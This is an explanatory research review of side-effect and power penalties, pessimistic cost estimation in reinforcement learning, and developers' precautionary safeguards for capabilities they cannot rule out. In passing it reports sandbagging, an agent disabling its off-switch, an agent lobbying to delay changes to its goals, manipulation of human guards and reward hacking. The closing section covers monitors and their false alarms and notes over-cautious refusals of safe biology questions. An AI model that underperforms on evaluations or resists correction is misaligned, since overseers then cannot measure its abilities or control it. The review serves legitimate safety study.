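The agent earned 1 point for completing its task, and a score it could not see deducted 2 points for the side effect. An agent without a penalty failed the first three levels. The full method achieved the best outcome in all five levels, although in the off-switch level this meant accepting shutdown and leaving the task undone. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce careful behaviour.

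When λ was above 1, the agent never reached its goal. Reaching it ended the episode, after which the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty was therefore 100% of its baseline ability, which left a negative reward of 1 − λ. This form of inaction results from penalizing losses of ability. A penalty on gains alone would not have applied to reaching the goal.

Larger tests used SafeLife, a set of computer-generated levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent moves around, creating and destroying cells. It earns reward for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. Its reward doesn't depend on the green patterns nearby, so damage to them is used to measure side effects.

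In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) tried a simple penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. This penalty measures change in the world, not power. Some levels had sources of random growth, which produced yellow cells.

| Task | λ | Share of task completed | Damage to green patterns | Disturbance of yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, no random growth | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | none present |
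| Building, no random growth | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | none present |
| Building, no random growth | 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | none present |
| Removing, with random growth | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Removing, with random growth | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Removing, with random growth | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

In the levels without random growth, a λ of 0.5 did not reduce performance but also did little to improve safety. With random growth, the same λ increased the disturbance of yellow patterns tenfold, because the agent kept destroying new cells to restore the starting state. At a λ of 1.5, the agent did almost nothing, and the remaining yellow score of 0.11 is about what random growth alone produces. In a separate navigation task, a λ of only 0.1 cut the share of levels in which the agent found the exit from 64% to 6.7%, without reducing the damage to green patterns.

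*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) had already described this kind of interference. In its example, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. An agent penalised for differences from the world's starting state takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating the sushi, which would change the world irreversibly.

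A penalty based on attainable utility did better. In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested it in SafeLife with one auxiliary goal and compared it with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward relative to no penalty | Side effects relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building, fewer green cells | higher | 28% |
| Removing red cells | about the same | about 75% |
| Building, more green cells | lower | 63% |
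| Building, with random growth | 111% | 39% |

In the task with random growth, an agent with the simple starting-state penalty usually earned no reward at all.

The agents with a penalty earned higher rewards. A penalty cannot raise the best reward an agent could earn, so the agents without one had evidently not learned the best behaviour. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have acted as an extra signal that helped the agent learn faster. If so, the benefit might disappear in agents that already learn well.

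The size of the improvement also varied. In a separate set of runs on the easier building task, the same settings gave 98% of the reward but left just over half of the side effects, compared with 28% in the table. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels.

Inaction appeared here too. The standard setting raised λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. With a final value of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and with higher values it stopped moving. Turner and colleagues explain that if the penalty is too severe, the agent has no time to adapt and settles on doing nothing. Adding a large margin from the start of training could cause the same failure, even if a more gradual increase would have left the agent useful.

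*Attainable Utility Preservation*, an online essay about these experiments, presents the method as promising for agents that are less capable than people and physically handle nearby objects. A 2021 note adds that the method will probably have problems in other settings, because distant effects may not change the agent's own attainable utilities.

More recently, Overman and Bayati tested a related penalty in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). They adjusted λ automatically in response to observed harm and found that this reduced ethical violations in text-based games while preserving reward.

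### Paying to learn about its own reach

The robot's charge for the unlabelled key is 10 because it doesn't know what the key opens. A test that cuts the standard deviation from 4 to 1 lowers the average charge by 6, to 2 + 2 × 1 = 4.

How much the test is worth to the robot depends on the job. Suppose the test has a 1% chance of error whatever the result. The charge is then 2.1 after a reassuring result and 11.9 after an alarming one. For a job worth 12, the robot would use the key with or without the test, and the test is worth 6. For a job worth 5, the robot would not use the key without the test. The test has an 81% chance of a reassuring result, which would let the robot gain 2.9 from the job after the charge, so the test is worth about 2.3.

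The margin creates the robot's incentive to test. With a plug-in estimate, the average charge is 2 both before and after the test, so the robot gains nothing by testing the key for the job worth 12.

Designers would welcome some of this behaviour, such as reading a label or asking a caretaker before using an unknown key. But the robot may also find it worthwhile to try every lock in the building or probe the limits of its network access. These tests could give it detailed knowledge of its own power, which would make that power easier to use.

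Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, describes an agent that runs a car factory and loses reward when its expected output is too uncertain. The penalty discourages reckless gambles and encourages the agent to gather information. It also gives the agent a reason to press the people around it to become more predictable. Holtman notes that road safety engineers already do this to drivers in a mild form, but he warns that an agent could take it far enough to threaten human freedom or dignity.

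Holtman's penalty is on uncertain task results, but the argument also applies to uncertain power. The delivery robot's power may depend on whether a guard will lend it his keys. If the robot cannot predict the guard, its penalty includes an extra margin, which it could reduce by steering him into a fixed routine. Restricting the margin to epistemic uncertainty helps somewhat, because the robot then gets no extra penalty for a guard who behaves randomly with known odds. It can still reduce its penalty by making an unfamiliar guard behave like the ones it already understands.

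The power penalty may deter some of this pressure, since control over a guard is a form of power. But according to the essay on attainable utility preservation, its agents do not necessarily avoid manipulating people when this brings them no power. Holtman replies that people can change the penalty through an input terminal, which his design protects from the agent's influence. This works only if they notice the pressure, which may be hard if it comes as many small nudges.

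### Charging for tests or freezing the estimate

To remove the incentive by charging for the test, a designer has to charge the whole expected saving. Charging only for the power that the test adds is unlikely to be enough. If the robot could use the key anyway, knowing in advance what it opens may add little to the robot's power, while the test still saves 6 in charges.

Holtman uses a similar device for another purpose. When people replace his agent's reward function, a balancing term offsets any resulting change in the agent's expected reward. In his simulated car factory, an agent without this term lobbied people to delay a change in its goals, while an agent with the term never did. A similar term could deduct whatever the robot expects to save by learning. But the robot would then also lose its reason to read the label, which is an easy and harmless test.

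The other remedy is to fix the estimate in advance, so that the agent cannot alter it. The 2020 SafeLife experiments used a similar approach for the auxiliary values, training the network that estimated them for a million steps and then keeping it fixed while the agent learned its task under the penalty. Designers could fix the uncertainty estimate in the same way, after collecting data under supervision.

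A fixed estimate removes the reward for learning, but the robot can still lower its charge by making its surroundings resemble the original data. The pressure on the guard would therefore remain. The estimate also couldn't reflect real discoveries. If the unlabelled key turned out to open the whole building, the robot would still be charged 10, even if the evidence now supported a charge of 20.

### Uncertainty that never falls

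An agent that avoids an untested key never learns that the key is harmless, so the charge for using it never falls. In the earlier example of the corridor and the control room, the agent never makes a first try, because the charge drops below the task reward only after 24 tries.

Over time, the remaining errors will therefore tend to be overestimates. If the estimate for an action is too low, the agent takes the action and the resulting data can correct the estimate, though perhaps too late. If the estimate is too high, the agent avoids the action and gathers no data to correct it. An unlucky early observation can have the same effect by making a harmless action look dangerous. If the designer also gives old data less weight because the world changes, actions that the agent has stopped using will become unfamiliar again, and the range of actions with a low enough penalty to take could shrink.

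This assumes that the agent does not plan ahead for its own learning. Suppose that using the unlabelled key once would reveal what it opens. If the first job is worth 5 and the charge is 10, the robot loses 5 on that job. But there is an 80% chance that the key is harmless, and then every later job earns 5 without a charge. If the key is dangerous, the robot can stop using it. Each later job is therefore worth 4 on average, so the robot gains overall if it expects at least two more jobs.

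A far-sighted agent may therefore escape lock-in by accepting the pessimistic charge once. But in doing so it takes a one-in-five chance of gaining 10 units of power, a risk the margin was supposed to prevent. Charging for what the agent learns, or fixing the estimate in advance, would stop the agent from reasoning this way but make lock-in more likely.

Data from someone other than the agent can ease both problems. A mentor can take the action first, designers can test it in a closed room, or the estimate can use data from similar actions. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a signal that the designer should give feedback. The robot would then show the key to a caretaker, who could say what it opens. This takes human attention, so it works best if uncertain actions are rare or one answer settles many cases.

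### When doing nothing is itself uncertain

All these arguments assume that doing nothing carries no penalty and has well-understood effects. A car on a motorway is an exception, since an agent that stops steering will probably crash. Suppose that the agent's power is 8 if it keeps steering, while the candidate models' estimates of its power after letting go range from 0 (after a crash) to 7. A pessimistic estimate of the gain from steering subtracts the lowest baseline, 0, so the agent receives a penalty of 8 for every step it keeps steering. Letting go carries no penalty, so pessimism about the baseline makes inaction more attractive in the situations where it is most dangerous.

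It also weakens the advantage that a margin has over a larger λ. Every action is compared with the same baseline, so uncertainty about the result of doing nothing can raise the penalty on familiar actions as well as unfamiliar ones. Calculating the difference within each model helps if the uncertainty affects the agent's power equally whether it acts or does nothing. For example, if a robot doesn't know how many rooms its building has, the unknown rooms may add the same amount to its power in both cases and cancel out. This doesn't help in the car, because only the result of letting go is uncertain.

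*Attainable Utility Preservation* responds to the car example by suggesting that the designer choose a better default policy. If the default is to stay in lane and brake gently, its consequences are easier to predict, and the agent is no longer penalised for avoiding a crash. Lindner and colleagues agree that experts can sometimes design a safe default, but consider this time-consuming and not always feasible, and call it an open problem for tasks that need continuous control.

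Random events create a milder version of the problem. To measure side effects in SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley compared 1,000 states from a run with the agent and 1,000 from a run without it. Even two runs without an agent differed by roughly 10% of the average number of randomly growing cells. A penalty based on such samples would include changes the agent did not cause, and adding a margin for sampling error would increase the penalty further. The error shrinks only in proportion to the square root of the number of samples.

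### Charging for losses as well as gains

Attainable utility preservation penalizes losses of ability as well as gains. When it is combined with pessimism, an action that might raise the agent's power by 10 or lower it by 10 receives a penalty of 10 either way. The agent then has a reason to avoid any action with uncertain effects on its abilities, including many that would make the agent safer.

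Suppose the robot has picked up the master key by mistake, which raised its power from 10 to 20. Returning the key would lower its power by 10 compared with doing nothing, so the penalty for returning it is 10. If the caretaker might also take the robot's other keys, and the robot could therefore lose as much as 15, the pessimistic penalty is 15. A penalty on gains alone would not apply to returning the key.

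But penalizing losses also protects vases and factory equipment. When Turner and colleagues penalized only losses in the gridworld tests, the agent still avoided trapping the crate and bumping into the person, but it disabled its off-switch. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the choice between penalizing only losses and penalizing all changes is independent of the other parts of the penalty, so a designer can treat gains and losses differently. One option is to penalize gains using a pessimistic estimate and losses using the ordinary one. The robot would then be penalized for the worst plausible increase in its power, while its reluctance to give up power would not grow with its uncertainty.

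## Experiments with pessimistic cost estimates in reinforcement learning

The experiments closest to a pessimistic power penalty use pessimistic estimates of cost. The designer assigns a cost to each unwanted event, such as 1 for every collision, and sets a budget for the agent's average total cost per episode. As with power, the agent may do harm if its estimate is too low and will lose reward if the estimate is too high. Researchers have therefore built agents that overestimate cost on purpose, and a few have varied the degree of pessimism to see how it affects safety and reward.

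Gaskett reported in 2003 that learning from the worst possible outcome did more harm than good when taken to the extreme. Later methods were more moderate. In 2020, Bharadhwaj and colleagues introduced conservative safety critics, which are networks trained to overestimate the chance of failure. The agent rejects actions whose estimated chance of failure exceeds a threshold, but failures occurred even with the threshold at zero. In 2022, As and colleagues used Bayesian world models to estimate reward optimistically and cost pessimistically. SOOPER, whose cost bound appeared earlier, uses the same combination.

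### A cost bound that decides when to intervene

At each step, SOOPER makes a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the agent takes its proposed action and then follows a cautious fallback policy. It adds this estimate to the cost so far, and if the sum reaches the budget, the fallback policy takes over immediately. Suppose the budget is 10 and a robot has already incurred a cost of 4. If the best guess for the remaining cost is 3 and the margin for uncertainty is 2, the pessimistic estimate is 5 and the sum is 9, so the robot carries on. If the margin is 4, the sum is 11 and the fallback policy takes over.

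Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including walking with a humanoid body, swinging up a pole on a cart and driving a race car around obstacles. They first trained a cautious policy in a simulator with slightly different physics, such as a longer pole or weaker motors. SOOPER and the methods it was compared with started from this policy. SOOPER kept its cost within the limit throughout training on all five tasks, and its reward was about as high as, or higher than, that of any other method that stayed within the limit. The limit applied to an average over many runs, usually 128, so individual runs could exceed it.

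In another experiment, a real remote-controlled car learned to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of hitting a tyre rose with the car's kinetic energy. By the end of training, the car earned about twice as much reward as it had with the starting policy, and every reported average cost over five repetitions was within the limit.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of pessimism, because the other algorithms differ from SOOPER in other ways too. Wendl and colleagues tested the effect more directly by varying κ, the multiplier on uncertainty in the cost bound. On the cart-and-pole task, the only one for which they report this test, higher values kept the cost within the limit more consistently without a significant loss of performance, although lower values earned more reward.

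Pessimism may have done little harm to performance here because the agent kept collecting data, which reduced its uncertainty. SOOPER encourages this with an exploration bonus for visiting uncertain states. When the bonus was too small, the agent explored too little to discover better policies that were also safe, and when it was too large, the agent spent too much time exploring. With a suitable bonus, the fallback policy took over less often as training went on. In a navigation task, SOOPER reached optimal performance from all three starting policies, despite their different degrees of caution.

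This arrangement would be unsafe for a power penalty because a bonus for uncertainty would encourage the delivery robot to try unknown keys. Once the robot learned what they open, no fallback policy could make it forget.

SOOPER's safety depended on how it practises in its world model as well as on the high cost estimate. Each simulated run ends as soon as the fallback policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that the fallback policy would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid situations that trigger the fallback. When Wendl and colleagues removed this feature, the agent continued to incur high costs on both tasks where they tested the change.

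In another navigation task, an algorithm whose fallback was to brake when it predicted danger kept its cost within the limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER. This supports the earlier suggestion that a well-chosen default policy can work better than stopping.

The proof of the cost bound assumes bell-shaped noise added directly to the next state. Wendl and colleagues tested a different kind of disturbance by adding random errors of up to 0.25 to control signals that range from −1 to 1. SOOPER still stayed within its limits without losing performance. They point out that this result depends on a sufficiently cautious starting policy.

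### Taking the highest of several estimates

Some agents can adapt to a new task without further training, by using a record of their earlier attempts as an input. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, gave such an agent a shield, a safety check that makes costly actions less likely. Four networks, called cost critics, each estimate the total future cost after an action, and the shield uses the highest estimate. When the agent has a fixed list of actions, each action's weight is

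weight = original probability × exp( −max(0, highest cost estimate − remaining budget) )

The shield then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose the remaining budget is 3 and the four estimates are 1, 1, 2 and 5. The mean is 2.25, so a shield based on the mean would leave the action's weight unchanged. The highest estimate exceeds the budget by 2, which cuts the weight to about a seventh of the action's original probability.

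The shield that Kwon and colleagues tested is more lenient than this formula. It first multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task, which offsets much of the pessimism. With a factor of 1.5, the budget in the example becomes 4.5, and the weight falls only to about 61% of the original probability.

The experiments compared the shielded agent with SCARED, the method used for the underlying agent, without a shield. Three tasks involved finding a goal among hidden obstacles. During training, the goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre of the map, but in the tests they were mostly near the edges. The other two tasks required simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, to move at target speeds they had not encountered in training.

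| Task | Return without shield | Return with shield | Cost without shield | Cost with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 247.8 | 324.4 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah | 252.8 | 154.3 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

In the remaining two tasks, with a simulated point robot and a car, the shielded agent at first had a higher return (total reward per episode) but also higher costs. After the first one or two episodes, its average cost was lower than the unshielded agent's: 2.99 versus 4.00 for the point robot, and 2.37 versus 2.95 for the car. When the budget was close to zero, the shielded agent sometimes exceeded it because of small errors in the estimate.

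The shielded agent also received extra training to predict what would happen next, so the table does not show the effect of pessimism alone. Kwon and colleagues separated the effects of some of these changes in the grid world.

| Version | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shield with four critics | 0.898 | 0.920 |
| Shield with two critics | 0.836 | 1.360 |
| Shield with one critic | 0.770 | 1.240 |
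| Extra training but no shield | 0.808 | 2.002 |
| Neither | 0.625 | 1.660 |

With a single critic, the highest estimate is the only one, so the ensemble adds no pessimism. Going from one critic to four raised the return by 17% and cut the cost by 26%, so pessimism did not reduce reward here. But the cost was higher with two critics than with one. Training also uses the same number of critics for reward as for cost, so some of the improvement may come from better reward estimates.

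Using the highest of four critics' cost estimates is mildly pessimistic compared with the earlier examples. If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate is on average about one standard deviation above the mean.

Kwon and colleagues also compared the mean and the maximum of the same four critics' estimates. An estimate is an upper bound on future cost if, at every step, it is at least as high as the next cost plus the following estimate. The table shows how often the estimates met a discounted version of this condition.

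| Task | Mean of the critics | Highest critic |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Point robot | 93.2% | 89.8% |
| Car | 78.6% | 89.8% |
| HalfCheetah | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| Ant | 88.6% | 89.9% |

Using the highest cost estimate helped in three tasks and did slightly worse in two. It can do worse because it raises both sides of the comparison. Suppose two critics both estimate a future cost of 3, then estimate 2 and 4 after a step with zero cost. The mean stays at 3 and passes the test, but the highest estimate rises from 3 to 4 and fails. A power penalty that subtracts one high estimate from another has a similar weakness.

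In HalfCheetah, the cautious shield reduced cost by 81% but also reduced return by 39%. The world model's prediction error was about five times as large as in the next-worst task, which Kwon and colleagues consider a plausible explanation for the shield's caution. In about a fifth of decisions, none of the sampled actions passed the shield's check, and sampling more actions hardly helped.

The shield also failed when the agent ran for much longer than in training. In the point-robot task, the training records covered about 20 episodes. Between the 20th and the 100th episode of a longer test, the return fell from 0.642 to 0.339 and the cost rose from 1.7 to 11.5, although the shield was active throughout. All four critics depend on the same encoded history, so an unfamiliar history can cause errors in all of them at once, and even the highest estimate may then be too low.

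### Treating uncertainty as failure

In Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, a safety filter changes an agent's proposed actions when necessary. The method, Dyna-SAuR, trains the filter entirely inside a learned world model. The filter earns 1 for every step that the agent spends in safe states where the model is confident. If the agent fails, or enters a region where the model's epistemic uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the simulated run ends with a reward of

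−1 / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99, this is −100. An unknown result gets the same penalty as a certain crash. Similarly, under a worst-case power penalty, an agent with an untested key would be penalized as if the key opened the whole building.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks. In one, a cart had to move to the edge of its permitted range without letting its pole fall. In the other, a two-legged robot had to walk without breaking its safety constraints. Over ten repetitions of each task, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than each of three other methods. On the cart task, it failed at most once per repetition.

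Infoprop-Dyna is the most informative comparison because it uses a similar learned model and the same initial data as Dyna-SAuR but has no safety mechanism. It earned more reward than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks. The other two methods also try to avoid failures. Dyna-SAuR earned more than both on the cart task and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian, the better known of the two, on the walking task. Avoiding uncertain regions therefore reduced reward, but by no more than the other approaches to safety did.

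The agent avoided permanent lock-in by gradually expanding the region where its model was confident. On the cart task, the goal was far outside the initial region. The agent collected data inside the region, retrained the model and filter, and could then go further. This worked less well for the walking robot, whose state has 17 dimensions. Its performance soon stopped improving, and Eisele and colleagues identify the difficulty of expanding efficiently in such large spaces as a limitation.

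Step-by-step expansion works better for a cart's movement than for an agent's power, because the cart can move slightly further each time and its earlier movements help to predict the next one. But a robot's first use of a master key may give it access to every room at once, and its experience with cupboard keys would do little to predict this.

Dyna-SAuR's training objective also includes a small penalty for filters that rule out more actions than necessary. When Eisele and colleagues removed this penalty, the filter still worked well, but the agent received less reward. A designer of a pessimistic power penalty might likewise need to reward accuracy, because an estimator could otherwise avoid underestimating power by always giving the maximum.

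### Learning from fixed records

An agent that learns only from stored data cannot try an action it is unsure about. It may therefore choose an action because the data contain too little about it to reveal an error in the agent's estimate. A common remedy is to make the estimates pessimistic.

Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, generate actions that are unsafe or absent from the records, and then train the agent to overestimate their cost and underestimate their reward. To identify unsafe actions, they first calculate a score for each recorded step:

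score = expected value of the highest discounted cost over the next H steps

If a cost of 5 occurs three steps later and γ is 0.9, it contributes 0.9³ × 5, or about 3.6, to the score. The score can thus flag an action that looks harmless now but soon leads to danger. Tao and colleagues report that their method performs competitively and is safer than the leading alternatives on a standard set of offline tests. But the method changes the estimates of both cost and reward and also uses the new safety score, so this result does not show how much of the improvement comes from overestimating cost.

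The score would be less useful for estimating power. A record of a crash shows that a crash was possible, but if the agent that produced the records never used the master key, the records don't show which rooms it could have entered. The highest power demonstrated in the records could therefore be far below the highest power available.

Wendl and colleagues used a simpler form of pessimism to prepare some of SOOPER's starting policies. They trained a policy on two million stored steps from a simulated navigation task, penalizing model uncertainty in both reward and cost. This policy stayed within the cost limit and earned a useful amount of reward. SOOPER then improved it considerably through online learning, again without exceeding the limit. The same approach worked on the real car with 25,000 stored steps, about ten minutes of driving. These experiments suggest that an agent can begin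 with pessimistic estimates and become less cautious as it collects data. They do not show how well the offline policy would have done without pessimism.

### How much pessimism is too much

Few studies vary the degree of pessimism while keeping everything else the same. Kwon and colleagues varied a related quantity, the strength of the shield's penalty on actions whose estimated cost exceeds the budget. They used the grid world and a version of the agent without the extra training, and they changed the strength only after training.

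| Penalty strength | Return | Cost | Cost per unit of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.780 | 1.816 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.765 | 1.800 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.769 | 1.750 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.593 | 1.489 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.382 | 1.057 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.218 | 0.948 | 4.3 |

The penalty made little difference up to a strength of 1. Beyond that, return fell faster than cost. At a strength of 10, the agent's return was 72% lower than at a strength of 1, and its cost was 46% lower. An agent trained with the stronger penalty from the start might have adapted better.

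Improving the estimates worked better than strengthening the penalty. With the extra training and a penalty strength of 1, the agent had a cost of 0.920 and a return of 0.898. Without the extra training, a penalty strength of 10 gave about the same cost but only a quarter of the return. A designer who can do either may get better results by improving the world model than by increasing the penalty.

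The strength in this table resembles the penalty weight λ, because it multiplies the whole excess cost without changing the margin for uncertainty. SOOPER's κ changes that margin, and raising κ on the cart-and-pole task improved safety with little loss of reward. The difference is probably partly because SOOPER's margin shrinks as the agent learns, whereas Kwon and colleagues' networks stay fixed after training.

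The range was much narrower in a 2025 study of language models. Developers often train these models with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. In this study, the reward model also estimated its own uncertainty, and the training penalised answers with uncertain scores. When the penalty had a weight of 0, the language model continued to engage in reward hacking, which means exploiting errors in the scoring instead of giving better answers. A weight of 10 worked best, but a weight of 50, only five times larger, stopped the model from learning.

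Other researchers concluded in 2025 that caution about cost had reduced reward too much, so they made their agents optimistic about cost during exploration. Optimism reduces lock-in, but the agent will sometimes discover a danger by causing damage, which may be acceptable in a simulation.

The units differ too much for a designer to reuse a setting from one study in another. A weight of 10 was the best setting for the language model and a very poor one for the grid-world shield, but the first multiplied uncertainty about a score and the second multiplied an excess cost. Moderate pessimism often made agents safer with little or no loss of reward, and in the grid world it coincided with higher reward. Strong pessimism could make agents nearly useless, and in Gaskett's experiments it also did more harm. The useful range was wider when the agent could keep collecting data. In Bengio and colleagues'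 slot-machine tests, where only moderate caution was practical, pessimism had no clear advantage over averaging. A designer would therefore have to tune the margin for each task, which requires some way of telling whether the estimates are high enough.

### Checking a bound on cost and a bound on power

The designer can compare cost estimates with actual costs. Suppose a method gives an upper bound on the cost of each of 100 similar episodes, and the bound should hold 95% of the time. If the cost exceeds the bound in 20 episodes, the designer knows the margin is too small and can increase it. If the cost never exceeds the bound, the true failure rate is probably below 3%, as long as the episodes are independent and future ones are similar.

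This check rarely catches estimates that are too high, because the agent avoids the actions with those estimates. It can also miss later failures, because a method can work well for 20 episodes and then fail, as the long test of the point robot shows. But if an estimate is too low and the agent acts on it, the resulting collisions show up in the data.

Underestimates of power may leave no such trace. Suppose we estimate that the delivery robot can enter at most three rooms. If it enters five, the estimate was too low, but the estimate could also be too low if it enters only one, because the robot may have had no reason to enter the others. It could carry the master key for months while making ordinary deliveries, and its behavior each day would be consistent with the estimate.

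Attainable utility is the value of the best possible policy. Testing one policy shows approximately what that policy achieves, and the attainable utility must be at least that high. A test can therefore prove that an upper bound on power is too low, but it cannot prove that the bound is high enough unless it covers every policy. Even a robot with five actions and ten steps has almost ten million possible action sequences, before counting policies that respond to what the robot observes. Stronger tests also carry more risk, because showing that the robot can enter every room may require letting it do so.

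In small simulations, however, a computer can calculate the true power and compare it with the bound, as Mohamed and Rezende did for their empowerment estimates. A designer could use these simulations to choose a margin. But the margin would be reliable in a larger world only if the estimation errors there were of a similar size, and nobody could check this by comparing the estimates with the true power.

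Checking the world model's individual predictions only partly helps. As the network socket example showed, a model can predict ordinary deliveries almost perfectly and still miss most of the robot's power.

Power can also outlast an episode, unlike the costs in these experiments. Kwon and colleagues restored the cost budget after every episode, and a simulated robot that falls over can start again. But an agent that copied keys and passwords during a delivery would still have them afterwards. By the time the agent's behaviour showed that a bound on its power was too low, it would already have more power than the bound allowed for.

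## How AI developers treat capabilities they cannot measure

Companies that build large AI models already follow a similar rule. When a developer cannot rule out that a new model has a dangerous capability, it may apply the safeguards meant for models that have it. People apply this rule to a whole model, whereas a power penalty lowers an agent's reward for particular actions. The rule also covers only capability, which is one part of power. A model that can break into computers has far more power on a bank's computer than on one with no network connection. The developers' records still show the drawbacks of this kind of caution in practice and, in one case, whether later evidence supported it.

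### Help with biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained that its policy requires these safeguards both when a model reaches that threshold and when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it.

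Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests related to such weapons. Some outside testers also found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Neither result proved that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic noted that this takes longer to determine as models get closer to the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic assessed at the same time, improved less and did not come near the threshold. Anthropic therefore applied the extra caution only to Opus 4, much as a margin for uncertainty raises the penalty for an unlabelled key but not for a familiar one.

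The safeguards include classifiers, models that read users' questions and Opus 4's answers and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some legitimate questions and to moderately increase the computing needed. Vetted organisations could get exemptions from some of the blocking. The safeguards also include more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it.

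When Anthropic released Opus 4, it was still testing whether the model needed these safeguards, and said it might remove them if they proved unnecessary. Ordinary use could not settle the question, because if nobody builds a weapon with the model's help, that could be because the safeguards worked or because the model was never capable of helping.

Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs programs for its users. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this but applied the High safeguards anyway. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold. Each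 recent improvement looked minor, but OpenAI believed that several together could take a model over the threshold, which it might have missed if it had judged each model only by the latest improvement.

In one experiment, people with scientific training outside biology took hour-long quizzes about producing anthrax or abrin, a plant poison, either with ChatGPT agent or with only search engines and other ordinary resources. The average score on abrin was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On anthrax it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without. OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect. But if the groups were independent, the published margins of error are consistent with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15 on abrin. A plug-in estimate would use the observed gain of about 6 points, while a pessimistic one would use a figure near 15. Both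 figures measure only quiz performance, and a novice would still need laboratory skills.

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all help with weapons and to withhold detailed, practical help on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, which can include work on vaccines. A second model checked every conversation about biology. On deliberately difficult test cases, it caught 84% of the content it was meant to catch, but about 35% of its alarms were false. Expert testers also reported 25 cases in which the agent seemed needlessly cautious about safe biology. *Risky Business*, from NTI, which works on biosecurity, calls the classification a significant step. In August 2025, OpenAI gave its next model, gpt-5-thinking, the same classification, still without definitive evidence.

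### Computer attacks

OpenAI first applied its High safeguards for cybersecurity in February 2026, to the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. A model is High in this area if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three sets of tests, each with a pass mark. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary for High but not sufficient. Because a model that passes all three could be High, OpenAI treats it as High.

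GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It completed 80% of the attack scenarios in simulated networks, compared with 53% for its predecessor. Outside tests by Irregular, a security company, were less alarming. The model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks and did slightly worse than its predecessor at finding and exploiting software flaws (72% compared with 75%). The best guess might well have been that the model was below High.

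This procedure works only if a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI calls its test results lower bounds, because better instructions or tools might reveal more ability. A model may also refuse to answer a question that it could answer, so OpenAI pessimistically counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and refuses to answer 8, its score is 58.

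Any rule that restricts capable models has a weakness, because a model can give wrong answers on purpose. A model that prefers fewer restrictions has a reason to appear less capable, just as an agent under a power penalty has a reason to lower the estimate of its power. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, the model's written reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment, although Apollo found low rates of covert deception overall.

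OpenAI's safeguards included sending some high-risk requests to a less capable model and asking frequent users of advanced security functions to verify their identity. Its cybersecurity monitor was less precise than the one for biology. On test cases that OpenAI chose to be difficult, only 37% of the monitor's alarms about users' requests and 24% of its alarms about the model's answers were correct. These figures would be different for ordinary conversations. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to catch more dangerous content. But because false alarms can also delay the discovery of real attackers, as OpenAI acknowledged, too much caution can reduce safety as well as usefulness.

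GPT-6 Astra is the case with the clearest outcome. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored all its work as an agent and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements.

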